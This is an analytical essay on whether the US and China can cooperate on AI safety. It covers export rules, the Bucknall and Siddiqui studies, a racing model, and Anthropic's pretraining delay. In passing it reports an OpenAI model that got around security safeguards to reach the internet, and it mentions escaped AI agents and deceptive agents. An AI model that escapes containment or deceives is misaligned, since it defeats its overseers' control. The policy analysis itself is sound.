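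Working jailbreaks, details of unpatched software flaws and test questions about weapons are among the safety information that governments most need to exchange, but they have to stay secret, so they can't qualify for the exemptions for public work. American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so even a closed workshop in California could require a license.

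A narrow exception could allow approved institutes to exchange test procedures and information about active incidents. It would be hard to write, because a collection of jailbreaks can be used both to repair a model and to attack it. But without such an exception, an engineer might have to ask a lawyer whether an export license is needed before telling a Chinese counterpart how to stop an escaped AI agent.

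## Whether safety is a contest of its own

China and the United States have little reason to fight over most safety knowledge, because one country can use it without leaving less for the other. An American company that learns how to detect deceptive agents can keep using the method after a Chinese company adopts it. But countries and companies also compete for customers' trust, influence over rules and the most powerful models, and safety work can affect all three.

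### What sharing costs the owner

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Computing time is rival, because an hour one company uses on a chip is unavailable to others. A mathematical proof is non-rival, because any number of people can use it at once. Owners can sometimes exclude others from a non-rival good, for example by keeping a training method secret. A public good, such as a published defense against jailbreaks, is non-rival and open to everyone.

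Knowledge about safety and knowledge about capabilities can both be shared without being used up, but an owner that shares capabilities knowledge loses some of its lead. A safety method keeps more of its value when a rival also has it, so a country loses less when a safety researcher moves abroad than when a capabilities researcher does.

Some parts of safety work lose value as they spread. A secret set of test questions is ruined as a test once developers have seen it, because they can train on it. A reputation for safety also loses value when competitors share it, because a company can't attract customers by having the safest model if everyone's models are equally safe.

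People usually provide too little of a public good. Suppose a new defense costs 10 to develop and is worth 7 to each country. It would be worth 14 in total, but neither country would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for the other. A government that wanted the prestige of being first might pay anyway, so some rivalry over safety could be useful.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared a nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, giving it basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized detonations. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

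### Which safety work rivals could share

Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from secrets. Bucknall and his co-authors examine four areas of research. In each, they ask whether a joint project could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | A safer way to cooperate |
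|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's security; one side plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Restrict what the instruments record; develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side bends the text to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
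| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful or inserts a backdoor | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Study how to make tests reliable, or test less sensitive abilities |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Evaluations are harder, partly because testers try to bring out a model's full ability, and a tester who shares a method for doing this also shares a way to make models more capable. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

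This ranking covers only the risks of cooperating, not the benefits. A common definition of an incident would be easy to share but might prevent few incidents. A joint test for bioweapons skills would be riskier and could still be worth more.

The two countries can also cooperate without working together. Bucknall and his co-authors distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. China and the United States could coordinate by agreeing to test every frontier model for the same dangers, while each keeps its test questions and results to itself.

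### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics on which Chinese and American views already overlap. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

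| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Evaluations; attack testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power |

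The overlap was strongest on ordinary product safety. On dangerous capabilities, documents from both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons. CAICT's benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed how much AI would add to what a would-be attacker could already do.

Siddiqui and colleagues still recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from criminal groups. Saad Siddiqui also helped lead the study that described evaluations as hard to share. The two positions are compatible because officials can agree on which dangers to test for, and on what result would be unacceptable, without exchanging the tests. For less sensitive subjects, the researchers suggest technical standards bodies, industry groups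 that work on labeling AI content, and unofficial dialogues.

The study's picture of the United States is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, and the most important of these, Biden's order, is no longer in force. China's TC260 has since written much more about weapons and loss of control. A new study might find that Chinese documents had moved closer to the old American position while the American government had moved away from it. Similar wording is also weak evidence that either government would make sacrifices for safety.

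### A model of the race

Even if sharing a safety method costs nothing, using it may slow a developer down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its speed is

speed = capability − safety

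The fastest team wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival has 0.6. If the rival takes no safety precautions, its speed is 0.6. The leader's safety level can then be at most 0.2, because any more would reduce its speed below 0.6. If it wins at that level, it has a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of disaster.

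The result is less grim if the teams dislike each other less. Armstrong and his co-authors use a number called enmity, which is 1 when a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster and 0 when it doesn't mind who wins. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities,

leader's safety = capability gap / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader in the example can choose 0.4 of safety. The rival could still overtake it by cutting its own safety below 0.2, but it would rather accept a 40% chance of a tolerable defeat than win with a chance of success below 20%.

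The original model has no way to make safety cheaper. As an extension, suppose a new method halves its cost, so that

speed = capability − 0.5 × safety

If its rival takes no safety precautions, the leader can now choose a safety level of 0.4 without falling behind, since 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Doubling its capability lead would allow the same increase in safety.

If the rival gets the same method but still produces no safety, the method frees no resources for speed. The rival's speed stays at 0.6, so sharing the method doesn't hurt the leader. The result changes if the rival was already producing some safety, say 0.2, because it can then shift the resources it saves to speed.

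| Most safety the leader can afford | Rival buys no safety | Rival buys 0.2 of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only the leader's cost halves | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both costs halve | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, sharing the method lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain without falling behind from 0.8 to 0.6, which is still above the original 0.4. If the rival uses the method to double its own safety to 0.4 instead of speeding up, the leader can maintain 0.8 again. Whether sharing helps therefore depends partly on whether the rival uses the method for safety or speed.

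It also depends on whether the method improves capabilities. Suppose the shared method raises the rival's capability from 0.6 to 0.7 but does nothing for the leader's. If the rival takes no safety precautions, the leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.2 without losing its lead, which cancels the benefit of making safety easier.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. On this reasoning, public estimates of the gap between China and the United States could make the race more dangerous.

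That conclusion may not hold when the racers can make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Information about each other's capabilities can lead the racer in front to hurry, but it can also let each side see that the other has kept a promise to slow down.

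These numbers aren't forecasts, because the 2013 model has one race, one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can repair some mistakes. American companies also race one another, so they would still be under pressure to trade safety for speed if China withdrew completely.

### Four views of the rivalry

Safety may be a shared interest because an escaped AI agent or an engineered disease can cross borders. Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, argue that rivals can cooperate on selected problems out of self-interest, even if they don't trust each other in general. The United States could publish a better way to contain AI agents because it would benefit if Chinese companies used it, just as it benefited from safer Soviet warheads.

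Others see safety as a field of competition. The US Commerce Department wants American dominance in AI standards and has used safety tests to warn customers away from Chinese models. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. The best argument for this view is that competition can reward good behavior. A bank or hospital that can't inspect a model has reason to choose a supplier with a strong safety record, so a country whose companies earn customers' trust could gain sales and influence.

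Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a larger American lead in capabilities must come first. He led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. He accepts that both countries want to keep AI-made biological weapons away from terrorists, but he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. McGuire recommends limiting talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, China would then have more reason to accept limits on both sides and to fear that the United States would catch it cheating.

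The fourth view is that rivalry crowds safety out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, isn't in a country's own interest, because it sacrifices caution and makes the other side more likely to race. People who hold this view often complain that the "but China" argument, that China might not adopt a safety measure, can end discussion of any such measure. For example, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, citing Reuters).

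These views are partly compatible, because a government could publish a method for containing agents, compete over standards and restrict chips at the same time. Their proponents disagree about how safety methods affect capabilities, whether China is sincere, what governments want to win and how competition affects safety work.

### Whether safety methods also improve capabilities

Some safety methods clearly also improve capabilities. Bucknall and his co-authors give the familiar example of training on people's ratings of answers. An American official who wanted to preserve a capability lead would have good reason to keep a new method of that kind secret.

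The worry is much weaker for checking the computing power used in a training run, or for a common incident-reporting form, because neither makes a model better at writing code. Filtering hacking material out of training data even makes a model less capable, so copying the practice would not help a rival develop AI faster.

McGuire's position therefore gives little reason to withhold such methods, and he doesn't say that the United States should withhold them. His main concern is that China would use safety talks to obtain chips and other technology. The best response is to choose topics one at a time, as Bucknall and his co-authors do, instead of treating "AI safety" as a single topic.

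### Whether China's commitment is sincere

McGuire doubts it. His best evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says the United States sent technical experts and China sent only diplomats with complaints. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which American and Soviet leaders quickly signed their first agreements on crisis communications and nuclear tests.

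McGuire was close to these events, but one bad meeting is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators and companies do at home. Measures that require them to give something up are better evidence. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek now requires extra approval before it publishes the weights of its strongest models. These measures can reduce risk even if companies take them partly for their reputation.

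There is less sign that China would accept a slower pace. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, rejected American calls for a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum on December 2, 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, quotes him as saying, "Development is paramount." Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. His opinion isn't government policy, but it is close to TC260's description of development as the first priority.

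China thus seems willing to adopt safety measures that do little to slow its AI development, as does the Trump administration. Sincerity matters a great deal in an agreement to slow down, because a side that cheated could take the lead. It matters much less when one side publishes a safety method, because the other has its own reasons to use it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game, and those who were behind more often chose unsafe development over safe. If governments behave the same way, the wider American lead that McGuire recommends could make China take more risks before it agreed to negotiate. A game played by individuals is limited evidence about states, but McGuire's prediction that a trailing China would accept limits is also untested.

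He also doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. If 18 months made China more willing to talk, an American official could always argue that 24 would work better. Unless Washington decides in advance when to start negotiating seriously, "lead first" could postpone an agreement indefinitely.

### Whether either government treats a lead in safety as a prize

Neither the United States nor China behaves quite like a government that wants to be first in safety. Such a government would probably fund the work generously, boast about the results and perhaps guard its best methods. Washington gives CAISI a small budget and publishes little about how American models perform in its tests. China promotes its safety framework abroad as a basis for international rules rather than as proof that its models are the safest.

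Both governments want influence over standards and international rules, and safety gives them something respectable to offer other countries. They do compete for this influence, but either could gain it without making any model safer.

Companies have come closer to competing over safety itself. Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Competitors can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

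In a contest over safety, the winner wants its rivals to copy its practices, while a government would normally want to keep a lead in capabilities to itself. But competition for researchers can spread safety practices only among companies that recruit the same people, and few researchers choose between offers from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Competition for foreign customers is more likely to spread them between China and the United States, since a company in Brazil or Indonesia can choose between Claude and Qwen.

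### Whether competition has raised or lowered safety effort

There is evidence that competition can both improve and weaken safety. Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible, though his company benefits from it. Tencent and DeepSeek have begun to disclose more about safety while trying to sell their models abroad, which is consistent with the idea that competition for trust helps. But several American companies have weakened their promises to pause, and OpenAI has made some of its requirements depend on what competitors do.

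One explanation for this mixed record is that competition rewards safety work that is quick and visible to customers. A company can publish a test report or improve its filters without falling behind its competitors. A three-month delay to study why a model behaves as it does is harder to justify, because customers see only that the new product is late.

Theory also gives a reason to expect less effort on slow, expensive precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt both sides, whoever caused it. If a company expects its rival to take the same risk anyway, holding back doesn't spare it from the catastrophe. Its decision then depends only on the advantage of winning, however large the danger is.

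That result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If one side's caution makes the other more cautious, the danger no longer cancels out. The players in the race experiment did respond to each other, so a safety measure could be worthwhile even if it seems pointless when the opponent's behavior is treated as fixed.

### The "but China" argument

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, though not a halt to training, so that safety work could keep up. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar concerns.

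The response to Amodei's safety proposal quickly became an argument about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump's instincts. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China, Qi reported. They could point to Amodei's support for export controls. His plan asked China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while the United States continued to limit China's access to chips, so Chinese officials had some reason for suspicion even if his safety concerns were sincere.

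The "but China" argument is strongest against a long, one-sided halt and weakest against cheap precautions. If a Chinese company overtook the American leaders during a two-year pause, American safety rules would have little influence over the most powerful model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before OpenAI released GPT-6, estimates that proposed safety tests would cost about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. The estimate rose to about 1% of the training cost after people at AI companies pointed to the cost of staff time and delay. If that slowed development by 1%, American companies would lose less than four days a year.

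Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument holds for delays of days or weeks, but not for a delay of years, because the measured lead is two to eight months. Policymakers who treat short and long delays alike will reject precautions that would barely affect the lead.

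### Anthropic's delay and the case for pausing alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but its smaller research projects are continuing (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

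OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the whole delay came out of the American lead, it would use up about two thirds of a two-month lead or about a sixth of an eight-month lead.

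The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the real effect is far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland considers that a slight underestimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the pause does little to slow the race but also gives China almost nothing. Critics can reasonably object that six weeks is too short or that it surrenders the American lead, but the two objections seem hard to reconcile.

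The benefit to safety could still be larger than two or three days suggests. A hundred people can do useful work on alignment while the rest of the company continues its other work. Better security for model weights helps both safety and the American lead, since a Chinese company that stole an American model wouldn't need to catch up with it.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training. Amodei suggests a law requiring 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

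Some critics consider this hardly a concession. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the driver should stop. Other readers doubted that the pause was real. One LessWrong commenter suggested that Anthropic might have finished training one group of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Evaluators inside the company could check this, though Chinese officials might not trust the findings of an American organization.

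Lifland wants a much larger step, a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States can't do it without an agreement with China. The pause would be meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and he would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

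Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that if Anthropic has an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its competitors have only 60%, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone.

The answer changes if stopping might persuade others to slow down. Suppose that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 90%, and that p is the probability that Anthropic's pause brings one about. Pausing is then better than continuing if

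0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8

which means that p must be more than two thirds. These percentages are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If continuing to race reduced Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to 70%, for instance, p would need to be only one third.

Conditional offers avoid some of this gamble. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were both open to slowing down if Chinese companies agreed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe a later Anthropic proposal for a verified pause that would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together. They treat it as part of the company's long effort to position itself as a leader in AI safety. Their reading may be too cynical, but an offer to stop if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until someone accepts it. Chinese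 experts would learn more about whether American companies mean what they say from a delay they could verify.
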